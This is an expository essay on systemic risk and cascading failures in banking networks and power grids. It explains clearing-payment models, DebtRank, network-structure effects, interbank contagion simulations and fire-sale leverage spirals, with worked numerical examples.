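# Systemic Risk in Linked Financial and Technical Networks, and Whether Large-Scale Data Can Anticipate Cascading Failures

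## What systemic risk is and what it would mean to forecast it

Systemic risk is the risk that the failure of some parts of a system disables much of the whole. Most writing on it concerns banks and markets, and the standard example is the financial crisis of 2007–09, but it also exists in power grids, transport and computer networks.

In 2009 the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national regulators, wrote the official definition of systemic risk in finance for the governments of the G20. Their *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* defines it as the risk of a disruption to financial services that arises from damage to all or part of the financial system and could seriously harm the real economy, meaning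 production and jobs outside finance. By this definition, a stock-market crash is systemic if it weakens banks until they cut their lending, but not if it only makes shareholders poorer. Dirk Helbing's 2013 *Nature* article *Globally networked risks and how to respond* defines systemic risk as the risk of failures that depend on one another in a network of connected components, so that the possible damage grows with the size of the network.

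A node is a member of a network, such as a bank or a power line. A link is a connection between two nodes, such as a loan from one bank to another. A cascade is a sequence of failures in which earlier ones cause later ones, as when a bank's default causes its lender to default on its own debts.

Whether a bank survives another's failure depends on its exposure, equity and leverage. An exposure is the amount one party loses if another fails to pay, so a bank that has lent $6 million without security has an exposure of $6 million. Equity is what an institution owns minus what it owes, and it is the loss the institution can absorb before default. If the same bank has $100 million of assets and $95 million of debts, it has $5 million of equity. Leverage is assets divided by equity, which is 20 for this bank. If the borrower repays nothing, the bank loses more than its equity and fails. A bank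 of the same size with leverage of 10 would have $10 million of equity and survive the same loss.

Bankers have always worried about borrowers who do not pay. Poledna, Rovenskaya and colleagues point out in a chapter for the OECD that this worry usually covers only the two parties to the loan, not the network around them. A lender has every reason to ask whether it will be repaid, but much less reason to ask how its own failure would affect everyone else.

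### Triggers and vulnerabilities

A trigger is the event that starts a cascade, and a vulnerability is the state of the system that lets the trigger grow into a cascade. In the crisis of 2007–09, losses on subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with weak credit) were a trigger, and the thin equity of the firms that bore those losses was a vulnerability.

In *Some Reflections on the Crisis and the Policy Response* (2012), Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US Federal Reserve during the crisis, used the distinction to explain why the cause looked so much smaller than the effect. He noted that losses on subprime loans ran to hundreds of billions of dollars, and that world stock markets sometimes lose more than that on paper in a single day without obvious harm. The whole housing bust wiped out nearly $7 trillion, but the fall of internet stocks a few years earlier had destroyed more than $8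 trillion and was followed by only a short, mild recession. His explanation is that many kinds of investors shared the losses on internet stocks, whereas the mortgage losses fell on a few highly leveraged banks, brokers and investment vehicles at the centre of the system.

This comparison covers only two episodes, and it comes from the head of an agency that had missed the crisis and might well prefer to think that triggers are unforeseeable. Still, the smaller loss did far more damage than the larger one, so the size of the trigger alone cannot have decided the outcome. Bernanke (2013) also acknowledged that "neither the Federal Reserve nor economists in general predicted the past crisis."

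The Federal Reserve has since organised its monitoring around the distinction between shocks and vulnerabilities. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes shocks as "inherently difficult to predict", while vulnerabilities build up and recede slowly enough to watch. Federal Reserve staff track four vulnerabilities: high asset prices, heavy borrowing by businesses and households, leverage among financial firms, and funding that investors can withdraw at short notice. They acknowledge that some risks are too new or too hard to quantify for this framework to catch.

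### Four ways failure spreads

The simplest way for failure to spread is through unpaid debt. A borrower defaults, its lenders lose what they are owed, and any lender whose loss exceeds its equity defaults in turn. *Economic Networks* (Schweitzer, Fagiolo and colleagues, 2009) describes financial networks as having institutions as nodes and the debts and claims between them as links.

Failures can spread through a power grid without anyone defaulting. When a line fails, the electricity it carried moves onto other lines, and the extra load may push them past their limits. If two identical parallel lines each run at 60 percent of capacity and one fails, the other has to carry 120 percent. *Predicting the Behavior of Techno-Social Systems* (Vespignani, 2009) describes how the failure of a single node or line can bring down a whole network in this way.

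Failure can also reach many institutions at once through a shared dependency, meaning a supplier, program or facility they all rely on. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns of "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers" among firms and public authorities, and the Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* mentions software malfunctions that disrupted financial services without an attack. The cascade in such cases may have only one step. Two banks that have never lent to each other can stop working at the same time because they use the same software, and a complete map of loans between banks would not show this risk.

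Finally, people react to what they see or fear. Before 2008, many firms paid for long-term investments with short-term loans that lenders could decline to renew. Bernanke notes that a panic can then start when lenders lose confidence in the borrower, or merely worry that other lenders will. During the crisis, some lenders demanded more collateral for each dollar they lent and others stopped lending. Borrowers then had to sell assets into falling markets, which lowered the value of similar assets held by others and gave lenders more reason to withdraw. Bernanke thinks these runs help explain why standard market indicators largely failed to forecast how abruptly conditions would worsen.

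For finance, Poledna and colleagues use a coarser division, between the links among institutions and the behaviour of institutions that sell or withdraw together. Records of who owes what to whom can reveal the links, but the behaviour depends on what each institution holds and on what its managers expect the others to do.

### Why a few cascades do much of the damage

Most failures stay small. A power line can trip while the grid keeps running, and a small bank can close while its lenders absorb the loss. A few failures grow very large and account for much of the total damage. Statisticians call this kind of distribution of sizes heavy-tailed, and blackouts are a well-known example.

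The usual mathematical model of cascade sizes is a power law, in which the chance that a cascade exceeds *s* times the minimum size is *s* to the power −*a*. If *a* is 1.2, for example, about 94 percent of cascades stay below ten times the minimum size, but the largest 1 percent cause about 46 percent of all the damage. Human heights vary much less, and nobody is ten times as tall as the average.

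The exponent also determines how much we can learn from past losses. Helbing notes that the standard deviation is undefined when *a* lies between 1 and 2, and that even the mean does not exist when *a* lies between 0 and 1. Without a mean, the average of past losses never settles, because a new record eventually pulls it up again. Real networks are finite, so their losses have an upper limit and a mean, but that limit may be far above any loss on record.

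One reason for heavy tails is that damage can lead to more damage. Helbing argues that the bigger a cascade gets, the more likely it is to keep growing, because it uses up the resources that would have stopped it. In his simulated epidemic among 2,500 nodes, each healthy node adds one unit per step to a common budget, and each recovery uses 80 units. Once the budget runs out, the infection spreads explosively. He chose these numbers, so the model illustrates a mechanism and doesn't measure a real system, but it shows why a cascade that is easy to stop on the first day may be impossible to stop later.

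### Four forecasting tasks

People who ask whether data can predict a cascade may be asking for any of four things, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for another.

Forecasters may want to know which parts of a system would hurt the rest most if they failed. The IMF, BIS and FSB suggest judging a financial institution by its size, by how easily others could replace its services, and by its links to the rest of the system. Even a small firm may have no immediate substitute if it settles payments for everyone. An institution's importance also depends on economic conditions. In a weak economy, the failure of even a minor institution can set off a general loss of confidence, so the three bodies advise against drawing a sharp line between systemic institutions and others.

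Or they may want to know how vulnerable the whole system is now, which the Federal Reserve's four categories are meant to assess. Like a diagnosis of high blood pressure, a good answer justifies precautions but does not predict when a crisis will occur.

Predicting when the next cascade will happen is a different task, and it is what most people mean when they complain that nobody saw a crisis coming. It requires knowing the trigger as well as the vulnerability, unless the system is so fragile that almost any event would set off a cascade.

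The last task is to forecast how far the damage will spread after a trigger. Helbing is more hopeful about this task, writing that the exact timing of a trigger is often unpredictable but the course of events afterwards might be foreseeable to some extent, as a set of probabilities. But a forecast of a blackout's final size is useful only if it reaches operators before the power goes out.

Each kind of data should therefore be judged by the task it serves. A record of loans between banks may identify the most dangerous bank without showing when it will fail. The record is still useful for finding that bank, but there is good reason to distrust anyone who sells it as a warning system.

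### Scoring a forecast

A warning system can raise a false alarm, where no cascade follows the warning, or it can miss a cascade. Lowering the threshold for a warning reduces misses but increases false alarms. A regulator who warns of a crisis every year will never miss one, but after a few years people will stop listening.

How impressive a forecasting score is depends on the base rate, which is how often the event occurs. When crises are rare, a forecaster who says "no crisis" every year will nearly always be right, and even a fairly accurate warning system may raise more false alarms than true ones.

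An out-of-sample test checks a method on events that its makers did not use to build it. Such tests are very important here because there are few large cascades and many possible indicators. Anyone who searches hundreds of data series will find some that rose by chance before each of the last five crises, and only testing them on other crises can show that the pattern was a coincidence.

A common summary score is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen pre-crisis period a higher risk than a randomly chosen calm one. Guessing scores 0.5, a perfect model scores 1, and a model that scores 0.8 ranks four out of five such pairs correctly. The AUROC doesn't account for the base rate of crises, so a model with a good score can still raise many false alarms.

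These measures work best for forecasts of vulnerability and timing. The natural way to test a forecast of a cascade's final size is to compare the predicted damage with the actual damage. Claims about which parts are dangerous are the hardest to check, because most large banks never fail. Governments also often rescue banks that are about to fail, for fear of what would follow, so the cascade that would have tested the claim never happens.

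### The hope under test

The case for prediction goes back to Vespignani's 2009 article in *Science* on techno-social systems, which consist of infrastructure and the people who use and react to it. He compared forecasting these systems to forecasting the weather. Meteorologists feed current measurements and a large archive of past weather into simulations, and the resulting hurricane forecasts save many lives. Forecasters of epidemics or internet traffic lagged behind, he argued, because they had no physical laws to start from and knew too little about how people move and behave. New data were providing some of the missing information about people. Websites that track banknotes had revealed patterns of travel, and one group of researchers had followed the mobile phones of 100,000 people for six months. He imagined "computational forecasting infrastructures" for energy, traffic, the internet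 and health emergencies.

According to Vespignani, the main obstacle is that data from normal times describe normal behaviour, and people behave differently in a catastrophe. They also respond to the forecast itself. Publishing a hurricane's path does not change it, but depositors who read that their bank will probably fail may withdraw their money and cause the failure. He asked for data on how information and reactions spread during real crises, models of how people's sense of danger changes the network, and real-time monitoring to feed those models.

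Most of his examples concern movement and disease. One is a simulated pandemic that starts in Hanoi and spreads through 3,200 populations. Another is the finding that travel restrictions alone cannot contain a global epidemic unless they cut movement at least tenfold. For power grids, he cites a way to limit a cascade by deliberately shutting down well-chosen nodes, and he offers no record of forecasting financial crises. In 2009 it was reasonable to hope that forecasting would extend to cascades in general, but his examples did not show that it would.

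Four years later Helbing shared some of the enthusiasm for data, and as a member of the FuturICT project he wanted to build instruments that would collect it on a planetary scale. But he focused on the links between systems. He argued that many disasters that pass for bad luck come from the way people have connected their systems, and that they can happen even when everyone involved is competent and there is no outside shock. In a dense crowd, for instance, small accidental pushes add up from body to body until people fall. If he is right, searching for the event that triggered a disaster is mostly wasted effort, because in a system with dangerous links some other event would have set it off.

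He also writes that prediction can be impossible "even if one had all the data in the world." This is the case when one system's losses feed into another, as when a government must pay for the failures of its banks, and strong links inside the first system give its losses a power-law distribution without a finite mean. The second system may then face losses of any size.

This argument does not rule out all prediction. Without a finite mean, the long-run average is useless as a forecast, but someone who could observe the first system's losses as they happened might still work out what was about to hit the second. Helbing himself allows for short-term probabilistic predictions, and he thinks researchers can determine the conditions under which a system is prone to cascades. He also suggests watching the weak components, since they tend to fail first. He notes that traffic jams mostly, but not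 always, start at known bottlenecks.

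## How one bank's default spreads to others

The bank in the earlier example, with $5 million of equity and a $6 million loan, failed because its borrower repaid nothing. Most failed borrowers repay something, and how much depends on what their own debtors pay them. When banks have lent to each other in a circle, nobody can work out one payment without knowing all the others.

### Solving all the payments together

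*Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* (Eisenberg and Noe, 2001) handles this circularity by solving for all payments at once. Its model follows ordinary insolvency rules. No bank pays more than it has, and its owners get nothing until its creditors are paid in full. If a bank cannot pay in full, its creditors share everything it has in proportion to what it owes each of them.

Each bank therefore pays the smaller of what it owes and what it has. In symbols, bank *i* pays

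*p*ᵢ = min(*d*ᵢ, *c*ᵢ + Σⱼ *a*ⱼᵢ*p*ⱼ)

where *d*ᵢ is its total debt, *c*ᵢ is the value of its outside assets (such as mortgages and cash) after any losses, and *a*ⱼᵢ is the share of bank *j*'s debt that it owes to bank *i*. The sum is the money that bank *i* receives from the other banks. A list of payments that satisfies the equation for every bank is called a clearing vector.

Suppose bank A owes bank B 60 and bank C 40, B owes C 50, and C owes A 30 and its depositors 60. Apart from these loans to each other, A has assets of 80, B has none and C has 5. A's total assets are therefore 110 and its debts are 100, so its equity is 10. B's equity is also 10, and C's is 5. Now A's mortgage borrowers stop paying, and A loses 30.

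Eisenberg and Noe's method starts with the assumption that every bank pays in full. A would then have 50 of its own and 30 from C, or 80 against debts of 100, so it defaults even in the best case. B and C would not default. In the next step, A defaults and the other two still pay in full. A pays out its 80, of which B gets 48 and C gets 32. But B needs 50, and C has only 5 + 32 + 50 = 87 against debts of 90, so both default as well.

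In the last step all three banks pay out whatever they have. Everything A pays ends up with C, directly or through B, so C has A's payment plus 5. A has 50 plus a third of C's payment. Both conditions hold only if A pays 77.5 and C pays 82.5. B, which receives 60 percent of A's payment, pays 46.5. C's depositors get 55 of the 60 they put in.

*Optimal Monitoring and Mitigation of Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2014) points out that the method never needs more steps than there are banks, because every step except the last adds at least one bank to the list of defaulters. The steps are part of the calculation and don't represent the passage of time, since all the banks in the model settle at the same moment.

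The payments are also unique under mild conditions. Two banks that owe each other 10 and own nothing else could settle at any amount up to 10, because each can pay exactly what it receives. Only one solution is possible if every chain of debts eventually reaches a creditor outside the network, as C's debts reach its depositors. If banks have also insured one another's debts, finding the payments can become much harder.

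### Why the losses add up to the shock

The owners of A lose 10, the owners of B lose 10, the owners of C lose 5 and the depositors lose 5. These losses total 30, the same amount A lost on its mortgages. The links between the banks determined who bore the loss but did not increase it. If the three banks had merged beforehand, the combined bank would have had 55 in outside assets after the shock and 60 in deposits, so the depositors would still have lost 5.

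Visentin, Battiston and D'Errico (2016), in *Rethinking Financial Contagion*, prove that this holds generally in the Eisenberg-Noe model, and they think many researchers overlooked it. The model rules out amplification by construction, so it can't be used to test whether a banking system amplifies losses. It was designed to divide up payments fairly, and for that purpose it assumes that everyone knows every balance sheet, failed banks sell their assets at full book value, bankruptcy costs nothing, and nobody refuses to pay. Visentin and colleagues argue that a real crisis violates all of these assumptions.

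Critics of the Eisenberg-Noe model also doubt that banks could reach its settlement without an all-knowing authority to organise it. *Banks as Tanks* (2017) offers a defence by modelling money as liquid flowing between connected reservoirs. The same payments result if every distressed firm repays its debts as fast as it can, so no regulator has to calculate them. But this still assumes that all the debts come due together. *Dynamic Clearing and Contagion in Financial Networks* (2018) spreads them over time and finds that the payments can differ from the Eisenberg-Noe solution, so a stress test based on the simpler model may misjudge which banks are sound.

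Whether a network amplifies losses also depends on how we count them. Paul Glasserman and Peyton Young add the initial shock to every missed payment, including payments from one bank to another. In the example, the shock is 30, and A falls short by 22.5, B by 3.5 and C by 7.5, so the total is 63.5, more than twice the shock. They argue that loans between banks serve a purpose, so damage to them is a real economic loss. That is fair, but the sum counts the same missing dollar each time it fails to arrive. If we count only how much poorer people end up, the total loss is 30, the same as the initial shock.

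### What bankruptcy destroys

L. C. G. Rogers and Luitgard Veraart (2013) assume that defaults destroy value. In a simple version of their model, a defaulting bank pays out only a fixed fraction of its assets, and the rest is lost to legal fees, delays and hasty sales. If the fraction is 90 percent, the three banks settle as follows.

| | Owes | Pays if default is free | Pays if default costs 10% of assets |
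|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 100 | 77.5 | 62.1 |
| Bank B | 50 | 46.5 | 33.5 |
| Bank C | 90 | 82.5 | 57.0 |
| Depositors' loss | | 5 | 22 |
| Total loss | | 30 | 47 |

A 10 percent bankruptcy cost more than quadruples the depositors' loss. Money shrinks at each bank as it moves from A to B to C, and the part that C returns to A shrinks again. The three bankruptcies destroy a total of 17, and the depositors bear all of this loss because the banks' owners had already lost everything.

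*Contagion in Financial Networks* (Glasserman and Young, 2016) surveys the evidence on whether 10 percent is realistic and finds little. The best figures come from Bennett and Unal, who measured legal and administrative costs in American bank failures from 1986 to 2007. Among the 25 largest banks in their data, these costs ranged from 0.33 to 13.19 percent of assets, with a median of 5.69 percent. These figures exclude losses from delay and rushed sales. The creditors of Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that failed in September 2008, recovered only about 28 percent of what it owed them, though some of the value was lost before the bankruptcy.

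In simulations of the Austrian banking system by Elsinger and colleagues, bankruptcy costs below 10 percent made almost no difference to the number of failures, but above that level cascades became much more frequent and severe. Modeling these costs as a fixed fraction of assets also has a flaw, because a bank that is one cent short loses the same share of its assets as one that is deeply insolvent. Glasserman and Young prefer a cost that grows with the shortfall.

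### Distress before default

In all these models, a bank harms nobody until it defaults. If A had lost 9 instead of 30, its equity would have fallen from 10 to 1, which would have alarmed any real lender to A, but B and C would have recorded no loss.

Stefano Battiston and colleagues proposed DebtRank in 2012 to capture this. When a bank loses equity it moves closer to default, so its debts are worth less to whoever holds them, even though it is still paying. The holders write down their claims and lose equity themselves, which reduces the value of their own debts. *Network models of financial systemic risk* (2017) gives the rule as

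*h*ᵢ(*t*+1) = min{1, *h*ᵢ(*t*) + Σⱼ (*W*ᵢⱼ/*E*ᵢ) *h*ⱼ(*t*)}

where *h* is the share of its original equity that a bank has lost, *W*ᵢⱼ is bank *i*'s exposure to bank *j*, and *E*ᵢ is bank *i*'s original equity. The sum covers only banks that have just become distressed, because each bank passes on its distress once and then stops. If a borrower loses half its equity, for example, a lender with an exposure of 2 and equity of 10 writes the loan down by 1 and so loses a tenth of its own equity.

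One can score a bank by assuming it takes a loss and adding up the damage this causes everywhere else. Battiston and colleagues found that some fairly small banks scored near the top, and suggested that regulators should worry about banks that are "too central to fail" as well as those that are too big.

DebtRank produces much larger loss estimates than the default models. In *DebtRank*, Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues (2015) derived a version of it from the accounts of individual banks. They applied it to the largest listed European banks between 2008 and 2013, cutting the value of every bank's outside assets by 0.5 percent. The network multiplied the initial losses by about three in normal periods and six during the crisis. Visentin and colleagues compared five models on the 50 largest listed banks in the EU, quarter by quarter from late 2005 to 2015. After a 1 percent shock, the Eisenberg-Noe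 model added almost nothing to the initial losses, even in the worst quarters of the crisis, while DebtRank added a great deal. DebtRank's estimated losses were already rising in the years before 2008.

Regulators would like to see such a rise in advance. But Visentin and colleagues did not have data on the actual loans between the banks, so they generated 1,000 plausible networks for each quarter from balance sheets. They also published in 2016, after the crisis, so their finding of a rise beforehand is not an out-of-sample test.

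DebtRank can also greatly overstate losses. If A loses only 5 in the earlier example of A, B and C, it can still pay everybody, so the Eisenberg-Noe model shows no further losses. In DebtRank, A's lenders write down their claims on it by half because A has lost half its equity. B loses 30 on equity of 10 and C loses 20 on equity of 5, which wipes out both. A then writes off its loan to C and is wiped out too. The shock of 5 destroys all 25 of the system's equity, although every bank could have paid its debts in full.

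The rule treats a borrower that has lost half its equity as if it had a 50 percent chance of defaulting and repaying nothing. This is far too pessimistic for a bank with 105 in assets and 100 in debts. The danger is greatest when loans between banks are large compared with equity. *Systemic risk measured by systems resiliency to initial shocks* (2023) explains that the outcome in the later version of DebtRank depends on the matrix of exposures divided by equity. If the matrix's largest eigenvalue, roughly the factor by which distress grows in each round, is below 1, a shock dies out. If it is 1 or more, any initial shock brings down the whole system. The largest eigenvalue for A, B and C is about 7.

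In the original version, each bank passes on distress only once, so a bank that takes a second hit later, from another neighbour or around a loop, passes nothing further on. *What is the Minimal Systemic Risk in Financial Exposure Networks?* (2019) notes that the original can therefore also understate losses, while the later version sends distress around a loop indefinitely. A rule in which small losses of equity barely affect a bank's debts and large ones affect them a lot may be more realistic. *Understanding Financial Contagion* (2025) describes such a generalisation, which lies between DebtRank and models where only defaults count.

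Visentin and colleagues prove that, for any network and any shock, the losses in the later version of DebtRank are at least as large as in the Eisenberg-Noe model. Eisenberg-Noe therefore gives a lower bound, but the proof doesn't show how far actual losses exceed it. DebtRank also assumes that banks revalue plain loans to each other at market prices, which Visentin and colleagues concede they do not normally do. Banks do revalue derivatives (contracts whose value depends on other prices), so the method suits those better. DebtRank is probably more useful for ranking banks than for predicting the dollar losses from a shock.

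### How the pattern of links matters

Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale (2000) compared systems of four banks that held claims on each other and found that the same shock can stop at once or spread through the system, depending on who has lent to whom. If each bank has claims on all the others, a shock to one is split three ways and the others can often absorb it. If the banks form a ring, with each exposed only to its neighbour, the neighbour takes the whole loss and may fail, which exposes the next bank to the same risk. Splitting the four into two separate pairs protects each pair from the other's losses, but if one bank in a pair is hit, its partner has nobody to share the loss with.

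Real networks have hundreds of banks, and the useful model for networks of that size came from outside finance. Duncan Watts (2002) gave every node in a random network a threshold, which is the fraction of its neighbours that must fail before it fails too. He asked when a single failure could set off a global cascade, which *Single-Seed Cascades on Clustered Networks* (2015) defines as a cascade that reaches a fixed share of the network, however large the network is.

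A node is vulnerable in this model if the failure of one neighbour is enough to make it fail. The vulnerable nodes are those with few neighbours, because each neighbour is a large fraction of the total. If the network has too few links, it splits into separate pieces and a failure cannot spread far. If it has too many, hardly any node is vulnerable and a failure spreads little, if at all. In between, the vulnerable nodes form one large cluster, and a single failure inside it can spread through all of it.

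*A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) simulated networks of 10,000 nodes and found global cascades well inside the region where Watts's theory predicted none. These happened because a cascade sometimes spread from one vulnerable cluster to another.

Prasanna Gai and Sujit Kapadia applied the same mathematics to banks, whose thresholds come from their balance sheets. Suppose loans to other banks make up 20 percent of a bank's assets, spread equally among its borrowers, and its equity is 4 percent of assets. If one borrower defaults and repays nothing, a bank with four borrowers loses 5 percent of its assets and fails. A bank with five loses 4 percent, which uses up its equity but leaves no shortfall, so a single default causes failure only at banks with fewer than five borrowers. A bank with ten borrowers loses 2 percent for each default and fails only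 at the third.

Lending to more banks thus protects a bank from a single default but exposes it to more banks that might fail. In a densely linked system, most failures do not spread. But if several neighbouring banks fail, many of the remaining banks have lent to more than one of them and soon face a third default. In *Contagion in Financial Networks* (2008; journal version 2010), Gai and Kapadia call such systems "robust-yet-fragile" because cascades may be very unlikely but extremely widespread when they happen.

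A system that has survived large shocks may still collapse under the next one, because the next one may hit a bank in a worse position in the network. We can therefore learn little from historical data about the effects of shocks to banks in positions that were never hit.

Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi (2015) worked out how large a shock has to be for dense links to become dangerous. For example, five identical banks might each have 100 in outside assets, 90 in deposits and 10 in equity. Each also owes 48 to other banks and is owed 48 by them, and depositors get their money first.

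Suppose five banks each have equity of 10, and one of them loses 49. Its equity covers 10, and its creditors lose the other 39. If the banks form a ring, in which each has borrowed only from the next, the second bank absorbs 10 and passes on 29, the third passes on 19, the fourth passes on 9, and the fifth survives with equity of 1. Four banks have failed. If each bank has instead borrowed 12 from each of the other four, the 39 splits into four losses of 9.75, and only the first bank fails.

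If the shock is 51 instead of 49, the first bank has 41 to pass on, each of the others loses 10.25, and all five fail. The threshold is 50, the total equity of the system. The fully linked network has the fewest possible defaults when the shock is smaller than that, but no pattern of links has more defaults when the shock is larger. A regulator who watched the fully linked system take ever larger shocks would see one failure each time until the shock passed 50 and all five banks failed.

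Above the threshold, Acemoglu and colleagues show that separation helps: if the banks form groups with only weak links between them, some can survive a shock that would destroy a fully linked system. Limiting the size of loans has a similar effect. If each of the five banks had owed no other bank more than 10, no single failure could have cost a lender more than its equity. International rules already cap a bank's exposure to any one borrower at 25 percent of its core capital, with a proposed limit of 15 percent between the largest global banks. Under such a limit, no single default can bankrupt an otherwise sound bank.

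Banks can become more connected by splitting the same lending among more borrowers or by lending each other more. Matthew Elliott, Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson (2014) separated the two and found that neither has a simple effect. Adding counterparties at first gives a failure more routes to spread, but eventually makes each route harmless. Erlend Nier and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations in 2007. As they added links while holding total lending fixed, the number of defaults rose, fell, rose and fell again. When they increased total lending instead, defaults only rose.

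Most actual banking systems have a small core of banks that all deal with each other and a large periphery of banks that deal mainly with the core, and none closely match these neat patterns. Ben Craig and Goetz von Peter examined 1,802 German banks and placed 45 in the core. A study of Dutch banks found that core banks held only a third to a half as much capital, relative to their size, as the others. If that is typical, the banks best placed to spread a failure are also among the least able to absorb one.

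### Simulations on real banking systems

Since the late 1990s, central banks have used simulations to test their own banking systems. They usually assume that one bank fails, set the fraction of each loan that its lenders lose, and identify the lenders whose losses exceed their equity. Those lenders then fail too, and the process repeats until no more banks fail. Upper (2011) reviewed more than 15 such studies in *Simulation methods to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets* and concluded that cascades of defaults are unlikely in most countries but could destroy a large part of the banking system if one started.

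Some of the most alarming results are less severe on closer examination. In simulations for Germany and the Netherlands, failures sometimes spread to banks holding about three quarters of the system's assets. But the Dutch case began with the failure of a single "bank" that represented the whole European banking system outside the Netherlands, and the worst failure of a Dutch bank brought down banks holding no more than 7 percent of assets. In Germany, state guarantees and mutual support among banks ruled out the worst case, and including them lowered the figure to 15 percent.

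The worst cases for Belgium, Italy and Britain were between 16 and 20 percent, while studies of Sweden, Hungary and Switzerland found little danger. Two studies, of the United States and Denmark, also found little danger, but they covered only overnight loans.

The results depend heavily on the assumptions. In the German study, letting banks offset what they owed each other cut the worst case from 76 percent of assets to under 10 percent. Researchers in many countries had to estimate who had lent to whom because records were missing, which can push the results in either direction. Nearly all the studies also assumed that one bank failed unexpectedly while the others stayed healthy, although most banking crises begin with a shock that hits many banks together.

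The few studies that allowed for common shocks reached different results. In Austria, defaults caused by other banks were rare compared with defaults from losses on ordinary lending, but they became much more likely once a common shock had weakened the surviving banks. In Sweden, where four banks dominate, if one of the four failed and its lenders lost 40 percent of what it owed them, this led to another failure in about half the cases.

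History gives only weak support to the finding that domino defaults are rare. Upper knew of no bank that had failed because of losses on its loans to other banks, although the collapse of the German bank Herstatt in 1974 nearly caused such a failure. But government rescues obscure much of the evidence. In one study of 104 failures, mostly of large banks, almost three quarters involved some form of bailout.

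Upper thinks the simulations can still identify banks whose failure would be dangerous, including some that size alone would not reveal. In Mexico, for example, the failure of certain small banks could bring down others. In his own work on German data, some of the same banks appeared dangerous however he specified the model. He does not think the simulations are ready for stress tests or for decisions during a crisis, mainly because the simulated banks do not react as their borrowers fail.

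### How much the network can add

Glasserman and Young use a different approach that does not require a list of loans. In *How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?* (2013), they compare a banking system with an imaginary copy that has the same equity at each bank but no links between banks. They apply the same losses on outside assets to both systems and attribute the difference in total losses to the network.

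Their limit on that difference depends on δ, the chance that a bank fails from its own losses, and β, the largest share of any bank's debts that it owes to other banks. If δ is the same for every bank, the network raises expected losses by at most δ/(1 − β). This is because a loss leaves the banking system when it reaches a depositor or another outside creditor, and β limits how much stays inside.

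For the large European banks in a 2011 stress test, β was 0.43. With a δ of 1 percent, the network adds at most 0.01/(1 − 0.43), or 1.75 percent, to expected losses. If each dollar of a failed bank's shortfall causes another 50 cents of losses, the limit rises to 4.2 percent. These limits hold for any pattern of links and allow for shocks that hit many banks together.

They also offer a test for individual banks. A bank's contagion index is equity × β × (outside assets ÷ equity − 1), where β is the share of its debts owed to other banks. The index is the most loss that the bank's failure can pass on to other banks. If a group of other banks has combined equity above the index, they cannot all fail because of that bank, as long as losses travel only through unpaid debts. Bank A in the example owes everything to other banks, so its β is 1 and its index is 10 × 1 × 7 = 70, far above the combined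 equity of 15 at B and C. Among the 50 largest European banks, the average index was only about 3.2 times the bank's own equity.

I find the argument convincing for ordinary times, but it says less about crises.

The limit is low only when δ, the chance of failure, is small. If δ rises to 10 percent, the formula gives a limit of 17.5 percent. The limit is on expected losses, which are an average, so many quiet years can obscure one ruinous year.

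The proof also requires that the larger a loss has already grown, the less likely it is to grow by any given further amount. Bell-shaped distributions meet this condition, but power laws do not. Glasserman and Young analyzed heavy-tailed shocks separately and found that if these hit banks independently, then at large enough sizes, one enormous loss that spreads is more likely to bring down a group of banks than separate losses at each of them. In their example with related shocks, the reverse is true. So the network matters less when banks are likely to get into trouble together anyway.

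### Defaults in company

Glasserman and Young conclude that unpaid debts between banks cannot do much damage alone, so a serious crisis must involve something else. They suggest forced selling, lenders who stop lending, and a loss of confidence that lowers the value of a bank's debts before it misses a payment. Upper's review and the 2007–09 crisis are consistent with this. According to the Basel Committee, which sets international bank rules, about two thirds of the losses that banks attributed to their trading partners' weakness during the crisis came from marking down claims on partners that had not defaulted, and the rest came from defaults.

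Lehman Brothers is the best test, because it was the one large institution that the authorities let fail. Its creditors lost heavily, but no major institution failed because of what Lehman owed it, although massive government support may have helped prevent that. The most important direct casualty was the Reserve Primary Fund, a money-market fund (a fund that people treat much like a bank account) that held Lehman's debt. Its liquidation started a run on other money-market funds, including some that had lent Lehman nothing. Lenders began to hoard cash because they did not know who would fail next. Upper doubts that the best simulation of the time would have predicted any of this, because it did not model banks acting out of fear.

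A shock can do more damage when banks don't know how they are linked. Ricardo Caballero and Alp Simsek (2013) modelled banks in a ring, one of which suffers an unexpected loss. If the others know how far they are from that bank, the distant ones carry on as usual. If they don't, each prepares for the worst, and after a large enough shock they all sell their risky assets at once. More banks fail than when the distances are known, although the debts are the same.

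The insurer AIG came closest to the textbook cascade. It had guaranteed pools of assets, including subprime mortgages, for several large banks. As the mortgages deteriorated, the guarantees became more valuable to the banks, which demanded collateral to match. AIG ran out of money to meet these demands, even though most of the pools had not lost enough to require any payment under the guarantees. The US government rescued AIG in September 2008 for fear that its default would bring the banks down.

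## Forced selling, margin calls and falling prices

Falling prices, which drained AIG of cash, can also spread losses between institutions that have never lent to each other. If two banks own the same bonds and one has to sell quickly, the price drops and the other bank loses money too. Economists call this kind of forced selling a fire sale.

### The leverage spiral

Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and equity of 5, and its managers want to keep leverage at 20. If the price of its assets falls by 1 percent, the bank owns 99 and has equity of 4. At leverage of 20, equity of 4 supports assets of only 80, so the bank must sell assets worth 19, which is 19 times its loss, and use the money to repay debt.

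Suppose these sales lower the price by a further 0.5 percent. The bank loses 0.4 on the 80 it kept, its equity falls to 3.6, and it can now hold at most 72, so it must sell another 7.6. If prices keep falling in proportion to sales, each round of sales leads to another.

| | Assets | Equity | Must sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 5 | 0 |
| After the first fall of 1% | 99 | 4 | 19 |
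| After a further fall of 0.5% | 79.6 | 3.6 | 7.6 |
| After a further fall of 0.2% | 71.9 | 3.5 | 2.7 |

The spiral dies out because each dollar of sales forces at most 40 cents of sales in the next round. By the end, the bank has sold about 31 of its original 100, and the price has fallen by 1.8 percent instead of 1 percent.

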